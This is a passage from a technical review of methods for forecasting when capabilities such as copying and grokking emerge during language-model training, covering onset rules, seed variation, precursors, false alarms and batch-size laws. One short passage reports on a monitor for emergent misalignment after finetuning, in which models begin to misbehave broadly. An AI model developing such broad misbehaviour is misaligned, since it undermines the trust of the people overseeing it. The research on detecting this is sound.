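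Some users need the average. A developer choosing a data mix for dozens of future runs may care about the mean score across them, even if individual runs vary widely. A score on a broad benchmark is an average over questions, so if the capability threshold is a total score, it doesn't matter which questions a model gets right.

But a single run's scores may fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint, and averaging reduces that noise. In *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits to individual versus average performance*, Estes and Maddox (2005) treated the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off, with risks either way.

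For forecasts about a capability threshold, it often helps to check each run against the threshold and then average the results, rather than average the scores first. With a threshold of 80%, the laboratory whose runs all score 50% gets 0%, and the one whose runs are split gets 50%. This average estimates the chance that the next run will succeed, and a forecaster can still plot it against size and fit a trend to it.

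Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts for large models need both this chance and the likely score of a successful run. Estimating the chance requires many runs at each size. If one run in ten succeeds, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Few developers could afford that many runs at the largest sizes, so most would have to extrapolate the success rate from smaller models. As with any other fitted trend, it would be uncertain how far the extrapolation holds and whether it applies under different training settings.

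## How is onset timed in a single run, and how much does it vary?

To predict whether and when the next run will acquire a capability, a forecaster needs an onset time for each earlier run. Determining onset from a run's scores involves several choices, and reasonable rules can give times tens of thousands of training steps apart.

### Rules for locating an onset

Suppose a laboratory tests a model every 10,000 steps, and the first ten scores are 0, 0, 20, 52, 48, 70, 90, 90, 90 and 90%. The table shows the onset under different rules.

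| Rule | Onset (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| First score of at least 50% | 40 |
| First of three scores in a row of at least 50% | 60 |
| First score of at least 80% | 70 |
| First score of at least half the run's own best | 40 |
| Middle of the steepest rise between two tests | 35 |
| Start of the rise, after fitting three straight lines to the scores | about 20 |
| First score of at least 50%, testing only every 30,000 steps | 60 |

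A first crossing of the threshold may be luck. On a test of 100 questions, chance moves a score near 50% by about five points, so the 52% at step 40,000 and the 48% at step 50,000 could come from equally able models. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a preprint on small models, therefore counts a task as learned only when accuracy is at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row. Under this rule, the laboratory in the example would have to wait until step 80,000 to confirm an onset at step 60,000.

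A model can also lose a skill it really had. Howe tracked induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters formed a strong induction head early in training, but its score on a scale from 0 to 1 later fell from 0.93 to 0.36. A rule that dates onset to the first threshold crossing would not detect this decline.

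In the example, half of the run's best score is 45%, so the relative rule happens to give the same onset as the fixed one. But nobody knows a run's best score until the run is over, so a relative rule can't time an onset during training.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fits three connected straight lines to each curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and takes the first break point as the onset. A single unusual score affects this estimate less than one based on a threshold. But the break point marks where improvement begins, which can be well before the model performs the task well, and the fit needs data from after the rise.

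The measured onset time also depends on the score used. Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures of the same copying skill in one of their runs. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. Accuracy counts only the model's top prediction, so the right token can move from last place to second among 50,257 tokens without raising accuracy.

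Widely spaced checkpoints can leave the time of onset very uncertain. In a model from the OLMo-2 family, Howe found no copying skill at 1 billion training tokens, but the skill was present at the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. The onset could have been almost anywhere in between.

These choices matter most for skills that improve gradually. If a score jumps from near zero to near 100% between two neighbouring checkpoints, almost every rule puts the onset between them.

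### Averaging when some runs never succeed

The laboratory now trains ten models with different seeds for 143,000 steps each, the length of a full Pythia run. Six acquire the capability, at 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 110 thousand steps. The other four have not acquired it when training ends, so their onset times are censored.

| Summary of the ten runs | Thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Mean of the six successful runs | 57 |
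| Median of the six successful runs | 50 |
| Step by which half of all ten runs have succeeded | 80 |
| Mean if the failed runs count as onsets at the end of training | 91 |
| Mean if every run has the same constant chance of success per step | 152 |

The mean of 57,000 is a poor forecast for an eleventh run. Only three of the ten runs had succeeded by that step, and it took until step 80,000 for half of them to succeed. The 80,000 figure is also imprecise, because five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 81% at that step.

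A mean for all ten runs requires an assumption about what would have happened after step 143,000 in the four runs that still lacked the capability. The last row assumes a constant chance of onset at each step and divides the total number of steps without the capability, 912,000, by the six onsets. Under this model, about 39% of runs would still lack the capability at step 143,000, which is close to the four in ten observed. But the data fit equally well if those four runs would never have gained the capability, however long they trained, in which case the mean does not exist. A forecaster should instead report the share of runs that have gained the capability by each step.

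The calculation is slightly harder if runs end at different times. Suppose the laboratory had stopped two of the four failures at step 50,000. Dropping them would make the success rate by step 80,000 five out of eight, or 63%, and counting them as failures would make it 50%. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes each run until it succeeds or stops. Seven of the ten runs were still without the capability after step 40,000. Of the five that continued past step 50,000, one succeeded at step 60,000, and one of the remaining four at step 80,000. The estimated share still without the capability is therefore 0.7 × 4/5 × 3/4, or 42%, which makes the estimated success rate 58%. This assumes that the stopped runs were as likely to succeed later as the others, which is false if the laboratory stopped them because they looked unpromising.

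### Onsets in the Pythia runs

The invented case resembles what Baherwani and colleagues found in small Pythia models. Their main task used a single prompt, a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. A model succeeded if its top prediction was the missing number. They tested the final checkpoint of each run and recorded a failure if the answer was wrong. If it was right, they looked for the first correct checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about eight tests instead of 154.

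The halving method works only if a model keeps giving the right answer once it has found it. Baherwani and colleagues report that this held in their data. Howe's fading induction head is a reason to check this again for each new task, since the method would treat a run that learned the answer and then lost it as one that never succeeded.

They repeated the search on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object. On all three, larger models succeeded more often and earlier on average. The failure rate depended heavily on the task. Even small models learned to complete repeated words early in training, whereas most runs at around 124 million parameters never learned to identify the recipient.

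Their plots show onsets scattered through training, but they don report the spread at each model size, so it is hard to tell whether onset times vary less in larger models or are only earlier. Averaging over successful runs would also understate the advantage of size, because it leaves out the small models that were too slow to succeed before training ended. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded, but ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

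Testing with one prompt gives a sharp onset, but other prompts may give a different result. Baherwani and colleagues trained ten runs at their largest model size, 410 million parameters. By the end of training, all ten could copy the main string, but only seven could copy every string tested.

### What patching showed

To find out what changes at the onset, they compared the last checkpoint before it with the first one after it. An attention head's pattern is the weight it gives to each earlier token. They copied one head's pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, changing nothing else, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. After doing this for every head, they copied the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect at the same time.

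This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed to give the right answer. No single head was enough. In the copying task, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the number to be copied.

The experiment is good evidence that the model lacked the right attention patterns, though the 16 heads were chosen for their effect on the same prompt that was then used to test the combination. It cannot serve as a forecast, because the patterns come from a checkpoint saved after the onset. It also doesn't explain why those patterns develop much sooner with one seed than with another.

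Their experiments on artificial tasks offer a partial answer. In one, a model had to work out which few cells of a grid determine each new cell. Models trained with different seeds learned the parts of this rule in different orders and at different times. In another, the initial period without progress was much longer for longer inputs. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right cells, that period shrank to about 100 steps regardless of input length. Finding the pattern seems to be the slow part of these tasks, and the time this takes depends partly on chance.

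### Do different models learn tasks in the same order?

Even if onset times vary, the order in which models acquire skills might be predictable. Liu and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks, using models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of these, 53 tasks are simple, such as making a word plural. The other 38 chain simple operations, such as making a word plural and then writing it in capitals.

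With a fixed threshold of 80%, the orders in which two models acquired the skills had an average rank correlation of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. The paper describes nine models, but its 45 pairs correspond to ten. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and factual knowledge, and finally the harder combinations. The agreement was similar (0.79) when onset required a score of 80% at three checkpoints in a row, but not when the thresholds were relative.

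Models can learn tasks in the same order but at different times, so a forecaster cannot predict onset times from the order alone. If one model learns three tasks at 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens and another learns them at 100, 200 and 400 billion, the rank correlation is 1. The actual onset times did differ between models. The order is most useful partway through a run, when a forecaster can use the skills a model has already acquired to judge which are likely to come next.

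The correlation of 0.81 may also overstate how well the orders agree among tasks that models do learn, because all the tasks a model never learns are tied for last. If two models fail the same half of the tasks and learn the rest in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.86. If they fail the same 15%, it is about 0.38. Tasks that combined reversing a word with another operation usually stayed at zero throughout training, so some of the agreement probably comes from shared failures. This could also help explain why relative thresholds give lower correlations, since a task is no longer tied for last once a model reaches half of its best score on it, even if that best score is very low.

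Liu and colleagues argue that the order in which tasks appear reflects how they build on each other. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both.

Wang questions this explanation in *Coupled Scaling*, using four training histories that Liu and colleagues had released. For each pair of tasks, Wang calculated how often two models learned them in the same order, timing each task by the area under its score curve. The order matched 91% of the time when one task was a component of the other, compared with 78% for pairs of unrelated simple tasks. But the first group always pairs a simple task with a combined one, so the difference might arise only because combined tasks are harder.

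Wang therefore compared each combined task's pairings with its own components to its pairings with other simple tasks. The gap shrank to about 3 percentage points, with a range of −4 to +9 when Wang resampled the tasks. Timing each task by its steepest rise instead gave a gap of −7 points, but that result is fragile because most of the component pairs relied on a comparison between only two models.

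Wang's single-author preprint is based on four runs, and its results are descriptive. It also tests a narrower claim than the overall correlation of 0.81. Models agreed on the order 86% of the time even for pairs of a simple task and a combined task that did not contain it. Wang's results therefore cast doubt on whether components explain the stable order, but not on the stable order itself.

The reanalysis also shows that a test's format can shift the onset. At one checkpoint, an OLMo-2 model scored 81% at giving a word's first letter as a capital but only 7% at giving the first letter, a simpler task whose test was stricter about the form of the answer. All three cases in which a combined task came before both of its parts involved this first-letter test, so that ordering may reflect the test more than how models learn.

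### Why do seeds matter so much in some studies?

The scatter in the Pythia runs seems to conflict with other results. Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings, and all of them learned between steps 5,650 and 7,400 to exploit repeated text. Wang and colleagues tracked individual tokens through repeated runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and also found similar learning times across seeds.

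| Study | What it timed | Seeds per setting | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe | Better prediction of repeated text | 30 | 5,650 to 7,400 steps |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Start of the rise in attention to the token to be copied | 3 | Standard deviation of about 2% to 16% |
| *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* | 50% accuracy on hard tasks | 3 | Typically 300 to 3,600 steps |
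| Baherwani and colleagues | Correct answer to a single prompt | 10 | Scattered through training, with some failures |

The percentages for Aoyama and colleagues are calculated by treating their published values as base-10 logarithms of steps, which fits the size of the numbers. The ranges in the table are not directly comparable, because using more seeds tends to produce a wider range. Thirty draws from a bell curve typically span about four standard deviations, so Howe's standard deviation would be roughly 430 steps, or 7% of the onset time. The two studies of induction therefore agree well.

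The capability probably accounts for much of the difference. Ordinary text is full of repeated phrases, and Howe's artificial language contained even more repetition, so an induction head was constantly useful for prediction. Baherwani and colleagues found the same contrast within one set of runs, where even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, while other skills appeared later or not at all. This is the most informative comparison available because the models, data and timing rule were the same for every skill.

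Model size explains less of the scatter. Larger Pythia models succeeded more reliably, but the models in the two induction studies were also small and their onsets varied little, so small size alone does not cause wide scatter. No study in the table repeated runs across many seeds with models close to the size of current commercial ones.

Differences in measurement also make some results look steadier than others. Pythia's checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, or from about 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens, so any onset in that gap appears at the later checkpoint. Howe reports that all five Pythia runs in one test acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, but their true onset times could differ by nearly a factor of two. Averaging over many prompts also makes results look steadier, and Baherwani and colleagues used only one prompt.

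Howe's range of 1,750 steps also looks narrow partly because it is measured in steps. It is more than a quarter of the typical onset time in those runs, but only about 1% of a full Pythia run.

These differences don't fully explain the scatter in copying. By step 1,000, the Pythia models that Howe tested, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, had become much better at predicting repeated random text. Copying a string of numbers seems to need the same kind of attention heads, yet its onsets were scattered across the rest of training. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy separately from when to copy. They found that the heads that mattered for one string overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as expected by chance. This fits the idea of a shared copying mechanism, but it doesn't explain why learning when to use it should depend so heavily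 on the seed.

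## Can the onset in a run be forecast before it happens?

Onset times from finished runs give a forecaster a range for the next run, but for some skills that range covers most of training. To narrow it, the forecaster needs information from the run in progress. The usual candidate is a precursor, a measurable change inside the model that comes before the onset. Precursors are easy to find once a run is over but much harder to use for advance warning.

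### What a scored forecast needs

Suppose a laboratory wants to know when a model will learn to add. It defines the onset as the first time the model scores at least 50% on two tests in a row. Before the run starts, it also chooses a signal to measure inside the model and decides that a reading of 0.3 will count as an alarm. The alarm comes at step 40,000, and the laboratory forecasts an onset between steps 44,000 and 52,000. The onset comes at step 47,000, so the lead time is 7,000 steps and the forecast is correct.

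One correct forecast could be luck, so the laboratory repeats the forecast on new runs. If it wanted its intervals to contain 90% of onsets and they contain 18 out of 20, the measured coverage matches the target. The width of the intervals also matters, because an interval as long as the whole run contains any onset in that run.

The laboratory also needs runs in which the model never learns to add. If a signal reaches 0.3 around step 40,000 in every run, regardless of what the model is learning, it will seem to predict the onset well when the laboratory checks only successful runs. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the capability in which the alarm still goes off. Runs that ended too soon are a poor test of this, because the capability might have appeared later and the alarm might have been right. Howe therefore used blocked runs, in which the capability could never form.

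Howe also argues that forecasters should always report lead time together with correlation. A signal that changes at the same time as the score will rank the runs perfectly by onset time but give no warning.

### Progress beneath a flat score

The onset can be forecast during a run only if something else changes while the score stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped, but measurements of the weights showed steady progress well before the jump.

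Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found something similar in grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new examples right. Their small models learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and formed the parts of the general solution before accuracy on new examples improved. In the same year, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues used oscillations in the loss early in a run to predict whether a model would grok, but they did not predict when.

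*Progress* can be hard to define, however. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* describes training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the right answer from a model's internal activations. At the last checkpoint before the onset, a model with 85 million parameters could not reverse a single five-digit string, but the probe identified 77% of the digits. But the probe is itself trained, and on one task it did well even when the model's weights were still random. Its success shows that the activations contain the information needed for the answer, but the model may not be about to use it.

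### The attention head that comes before copying

Howe chose the copying done by induction heads because it has a known precursor, the previous-token head. When "A B" appeared earlier and A comes up again, the model predicts B in two steps. First, a previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of B is marked with A. Then an induction head in a later layer finds the position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position. The induction head needs these marks, so the previous-token head should form first.

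The main experiment used the 30 two-layer models that were trained on a repetitive artificial language and differed only in seed. Howe counted copying as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 nats on two tests in a row. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

The rank correlation between alarm times and onset times was 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the onset, or about 15% of the time the model took to reach it, and the lead time varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. Howe also set an alarm on the training loss, choosing the best threshold in hindsight. Its correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps after the onset. The first slight improvements in copying did not predict the onset time (correlation −0.03). A rule based on batch size and context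 length gives one onset time per configuration, so it would not distinguish these runs either.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval about 300 steps wide, which then contained the onset in all 15 of the other runs. That is compatible with a true coverage as low as 82%, but it is a good result for such a narrow interval.

There were no alarms in 15 blocked runs. Five used models with only one layer, and the other ten trained models on the same language with the repetition removed. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in those ten models and set off false alarms. Without repetition, however, the previous token was not useful to the models, so their scores never rose above 0.061 and the ten runs were an easy test for false alarms.

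### Blind tests and a harder language

Howe then froze the rule, recorded it in a public code repository and trained new models under conditions where it had not been tried. The table also includes a later test of a revised rule.

| Test | Onsets inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, original settings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition (blind) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
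| New artificial language (blind) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule (blind) | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe next tried to make the rule fail by designing a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without any repetition. A previous-token head is useful on its own in this language, so it should form even in a model that can never learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400.

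Requiring two signs at the same test, the previous-token score and a slight improvement in copying, fixed the problem. Howe had specified this combination before the runs began. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten successful runs on the same language, it ranked the onsets in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs.

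Previous-token heads form early in this language anyway, so the timing of the combined alarm probably depends on the copying signal. In the original language, early copying gave no information about timing. A forecaster moving to a third kind of data would therefore not know in advance which signal would be informative.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The first rule forecast the onset at a fixed 975 steps after the alarm. To find out why this had worked under new conditions, Howe changed the learning rate and the batch size. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. At half the learning rate, a gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200, and the rule would forecast the onset more than 1,000 steps too early. The rule had passed the earlier blind tests because the changes made in them happened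 to leave the pace of learning much the same.

The ratio was steadier. Across 80 runs with onset times that differed by up to a factor of three, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to onset, with a range from 74% to 90%. Howe turned this into the final rule:

1.11 × alarm step ≤ onset step ≤ 1.36 × alarm step

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast interval runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, with a best guess of about 5,950. Howe found the ratio of onset step to alarm step by looking back at existing runs, then fixed the interval and tested it at a new learning rate, where it contained all five onsets. That result is compatible with a true coverage of only 55%, so it is much weaker evidence than the 80 runs that suggested the rule.

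The final rule is also much less precise than the fixed delay. In the original 30 runs, a typical alarm came around step 5,500, which gives an interval nearly 1,400 steps wide, but all 30 onsets fell within 1,750 steps of each other. A forecaster who already had those runs could do almost as well by quoting the range of past onset times. The rule is more useful when the learning rate or batch size changes, because the old range then no longer applies.

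These results come from an unreviewed preprint by one author. They cover one capability, mostly in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and nobody outside the project oversaw the advance registration of the tests. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. There is no explanation yet for why the alarm comes at 84% of the time to onset, and the ratio may differ for other capabilities. The method also depends on knowing the precursor beforehand, and nobody has identified one for most of the capabilities that worry developers.

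### Forecasting grokking

Researchers have tried to forecast grokking from a wider range of signals. Grokking is convenient for testing forecasts because some models that memorize the training data don't go on to generalize, and these can be used to measure false alarms.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tracked the probability small models gave to the right answers on 100 training examples. They fitted a simple linear model to the changes over short stretches of training, and set an alarm to go off when the fit's error stayed above ten times its usual level for two stretches in a row. They tested the alarm on 17 new runs, five of which grokked.

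| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Error above 10 times its usual level, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Error above 20 times its usual level | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

With the middle rule, four of ten alarms were correct, so an alarm raised the chance of grokking only from 29% to 40%. On another set of seeds, the same rule rarely raised an alarm and caught no grokking runs. Reporting only the median lead of 1,068 steps would make the method look far better than it is.

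*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a much longer mean lead, 12,370 steps, for one-layer models with ten seeds. Its forecaster keeps updating its estimate of when grokking will happen, and the paper measures the lead from the first estimate within 20% of the true time. Useful information was therefore available early, but someone relying on the forecast during a run could not have known when to start trusting it, because the true time is not yet known.

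In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much swapping the order of two training batches changes the resulting weights. On a task of translating commands into actions, this measure rose before grokking in all 11 runs where both the rise and the grokking could be dated. Disturbing training in ways that increased the measure made grokking come about 32% sooner, which suggests that the signal is connected to the cause of grokking.

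In these runs, the lead grew faster than the onset time. The fitted formula for the lead is 0.149·t^1.18, where t is the step at which grokking occurs. For a model that groks at step 1,700, this gives a lead of nearly 1,000 steps, or 57% of the steps up to that point. The formula cannot hold for models that grok after about step 39,000, because it gives a lead longer than the time since training began. It also disagrees with the constant ratio that Howe found for copying, so neither pattern can safely be assumed for a new capability.

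Howe found other problems with forecasting in a study of 466 grokking runs. A forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, with no false alarms in runs where the model had learned the wrong structure. It stopped working on runs in which other interventions had changed the size of the weights, because it used that size to suppress false alarms. A second signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed when Howe repeated the test on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

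### Predicting the model size at which grokking begins

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) forecasts the model size needed for grokking instead of the training step at which it occurs. In its experiments on modular division, small models that succeeded learned the general rule without memorizing the examples first. Larger ones memorized first and generalized later, which is grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that both memorizing and generalizing get faster as models grow, but memorizing speeds up more, so above some size it happens first.

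To measure the two speeds separately, they timed how long models of each size took to memorize random answers and how long they took to generalize on the real task. They predicted that a delay between memorizing and generalizing would first appear at the size where the two times are equal, and compared that size with the smallest one at which all ten seeds showed the delay.

Across ten versions of the task, each with a different prime number as its modulus, the rank correlation between predicted and actual sizes was 0.988. The predictions were consistently too high, and grokking typically began at a size 32% below the predicted one. This error is harder to correct than a constant one because the median shortfall varied with the training settings, from about 5% in one setting to 78% in another.

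The high correlation also describes a narrow set of conditions, because many cases dropped out of the comparison when either the predicted or the actual size could not be determined. Song and Ye could use 19 of 42 combinations of setting and prime when they varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, 6 of 25 when they varied the learning rate, and 2 of 25 when they varied the number of layers.

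Song and Ye call the comparison a diagnostic, not an independent forecast. The time to generalize comes from the same accuracy records as the delay being predicted, so by the time a forecaster has measured it, the delay is already known. For a harder test, they fitted formulas to primes up to 139 and extended them to larger primes. The formulas implied that no model of any size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168. At the primes 173, 181 and 191, five of the sizes they tried still did, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The formulas correctly predicted that consistent grokking would stop as the primes grew, but put the limit somewhat too low.

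### Precursors in larger models

Evidence from larger models mostly concerns the order of events. Howe examined public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, and in every case the previous-token head formed before copying. In the first OLMo model, the head was present at 8 billion tokens, and copying passed its threshold at the 12-billion-token checkpoint. Each of these models comes from a single run, so they can't show whether an earlier precursor means an earlier onset.

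In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured how much each attention head's output varied across 2,000 test sequences, using three models with about a billion active parameters each and ten checkpoints per model. In all ten induction heads that Xu followed, this variety rose at least one checkpoint before the head began to specialize in induction. In Pythia, the best head's variety had already jumped at 0.5 billion tokens, and its specialization was clear at 6.3 billion. The apparent twelvefold lead could be as small as twofold, because the previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion tokens and the head could have specialized soon after it.

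Xu chose these heads by looking at the finished models, which a forecaster can't do. The signal also rises in heads that end up doing something else, so a forecaster can't use it to tell which skill is coming. The right heads are also hard to identify early. Of all the heads involved in induction either when it first appeared or in the final model, only about a third were involved at both points.

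The precursor in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* is a collapse and recovery in the variety of a model's internal activations. In the paper's largest model, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the recovery came by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the model showed clear signs of success on a hard test of logical deduction. On seven easier tests, there was no measurable gap between the precursor and the capability.

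The collapse happened within the first few hundred steps on every test, so it would appear to give a very long lead on anything the model learned late. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model went through the same collapse and recovery on the deduction test, but its score peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so treating the collapse as a warning would have produced a false alarm.

One OLMo-2 model also developed part of a mechanism without the capability. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces three parts of the mechanism for a task in which the model has to find the right label among examples in its prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model had all three parts by 630 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model developed two of them but still could not do the task after 4 trillion tokens. An alarm based on either of those two parts would have been wrong for the smaller model.

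*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a warning system for models that start to misbehave broadly after finetuning on a narrow set of examples. The system raises an alarm when the predicted rate of misaligned behaviour reaches 6%, the same threshold that defines onset. Of the 24 alarms that could be timed, four came before onset, 16 came at the same checkpoint and four came after. The false-positive rate was 2%, and all five false positives came in runs that later crossed the threshold. The system detects onset well but does not forecast it, because its median lead is zero.

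### Why one run per design is not enough

The companies that train the largest models usually have only one full-size run of each design, which is too few to calibrate an interval. Suppose a developer has recorded the forecast errors for *n* earlier runs. If the next run is comparable, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the largest earlier error is n/(n + 1).

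An interval as wide as the largest earlier error has 90% coverage with nine earlier runs and 50% with one. A developer starting the first run of a new design has no comparable errors and must assume that errors from an older or smaller design still apply. Howe's tests with a different learning rate and batch size show that this assumption can easily fail.

To supply the missing runs, a developer could train many small models of the new design, measure the ratio between alarm and onset, and apply it to the full-size run. This would work only if the ratio were the same at both scales. Howe's blind test of model size only widened the layers from 256 to 320 units, a tiny change compared with the step from a pilot model to a commercial one.

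If the ratio did carry over, the warning might still be short. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and the capability appears on day 60. The alarm would come around day 51, with a forecast interval from day 56 to day 69. About nine days is enough time to prepare extra tests or pause the run, but probably not to develop new safeguards.

Blocked runs would let a developer estimate the false-alarm rate, which can't be measured from successful runs. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical next step, and suggests making them by removing the training data a capability depends on or by changing the architecture. The library would need to include models that use the precursor for something else, since such models exposed the fault in the original rule. A developer would need 59 blocked runs with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below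 5%.

At that number, the blocked models would have to be small. A small model may fail because of its size, as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model apparently did, while a larger one trained on the same data succeeds. Removing the necessary data is therefore the better method if the results are meant to apply to a large run. Even then, blocked runs only show how often an alarm is false, so measuring its lead time and coverage takes repeated runs in which the capability appears.

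## How do training settings move onset times and fitted slopes?

Pilot runs rarely share all their settings with the run a developer wants to forecast. Large runs tend to use bigger batches, longer contexts and different learning rates. Any of these can change an onset time or a fitted slope, and researchers have measured some of the effects, mostly in small models.

### A law for induction heads

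The clearest rule for converting onset times between settings covers induction heads, the attention heads behind copying. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the batch size at one context length, then the context length at one batch size, and took the start of the rise in attention to the right token as the onset. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length in tokens, the onset comes at step

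U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Each step covers B × C tokens, so the onset in tokens is e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38. Doubling the batch size therefore makes the onset 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. The table shows this for a context length of 1,024. The measured steps are averages over three seeds, assuming the published values are base-10 logarithms.

| Batch size | Onset step from the law | Onset in tokens from the law (millions) | Measured onset step |
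|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 | 3,210 |
| 128 | 1,300 | 170 | 970 |
| 512 | 776 | 407 | 810 |
| 1,024 | 600 | 630 | none |

If a laboratory's hardware processes the same number of tokens each day, the larger batch makes the capability appear on a later day, even though it appears at a lower step number.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models, including six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and observed onsets in tokens was 0.986, but this overstates how well the law predicts, because both token counts are onset steps multiplied by B × C, which is known in advance and ranges from about 500 to 2 million. In a harder test, predicting the onset step for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still a good result. Model size made no detectable difference, but every model above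 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, and all six Pythia models had the same batch size and context length.

Onsets varied little between seeds, but a refit to the six combinations of settings with three seeds each gave a batch exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.37. The measured steps in the table suggest that no single exponent is right. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the onset step by 70%, compared with 54% under the law, while increasing it from 128 to 512 cut the step by only 16%, compared with 40%. A forecaster who used the law to extrapolate from the onset measured at 128 would have expected onset near step 580 at a batch size of 512, which is much too early. The effect of increasing context length also levels off. At a batch size of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the onset step by 11%, compared with 35% under the law.

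Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond some batch size, extra text no longer improves the direction of each step. If so, moving from 512 to 1,024 would save fewer steps than the table implies and use more tokens.

The learning rate may also contribute to the flattening. All the models trained for this study had the same peak learning rate, and the rate then fell over a run of a billion tokens. With a batch size of 16, the onset came about 5% of the way through the run, when the learning rate was near its peak. With a batch size of 512, it came about 43% of the way through, by which point the learning rate had dropped to roughly 60% of its peak if the schedule ended at zero. The law has no term for the learning rate, so it can't separate the two effects.

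### What the training data change

The training data can determine whether an induction head forms at all. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared within a passage (its frequency) and how often the reappearing token had the same successor as before (its reliability). The head formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. This is apparently because copying usually gives the wrong answer when reliability is low.

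In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied how data affect when sparse attention emerges. Sparse attention means attending to only a few of the tokens in the context, as induction heads do. In their simplest task, a model receives *n* tokens, each a list of *d* numbers, and must produce an answer that depends on only one token.

At first the model attends equally to all *n* tokens, so the relevant one makes up only 1/*n* of what it uses. The weights that turn that token into an answer therefore learn slowly, and until they start to work, nothing pushes the attention towards the right token. Once they do, the attention and the weights give each other a clearer signal as they improve, and the loss drops suddenly. Using simplified equations, Zucchet and colleagues derived that the length of the initial plateau is proportional to *n*√*d*/*r*, up to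 a logarithmic factor, where *r* is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence.

They then measured how long the plateau lasted in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in current language models. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplies the plateau's length, calculated from their fitted power laws.

| Change | Simplified model | Two-layer transformer |
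|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens in the sequence | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Twice as many numbers per token | 1.4 | 2.4 |
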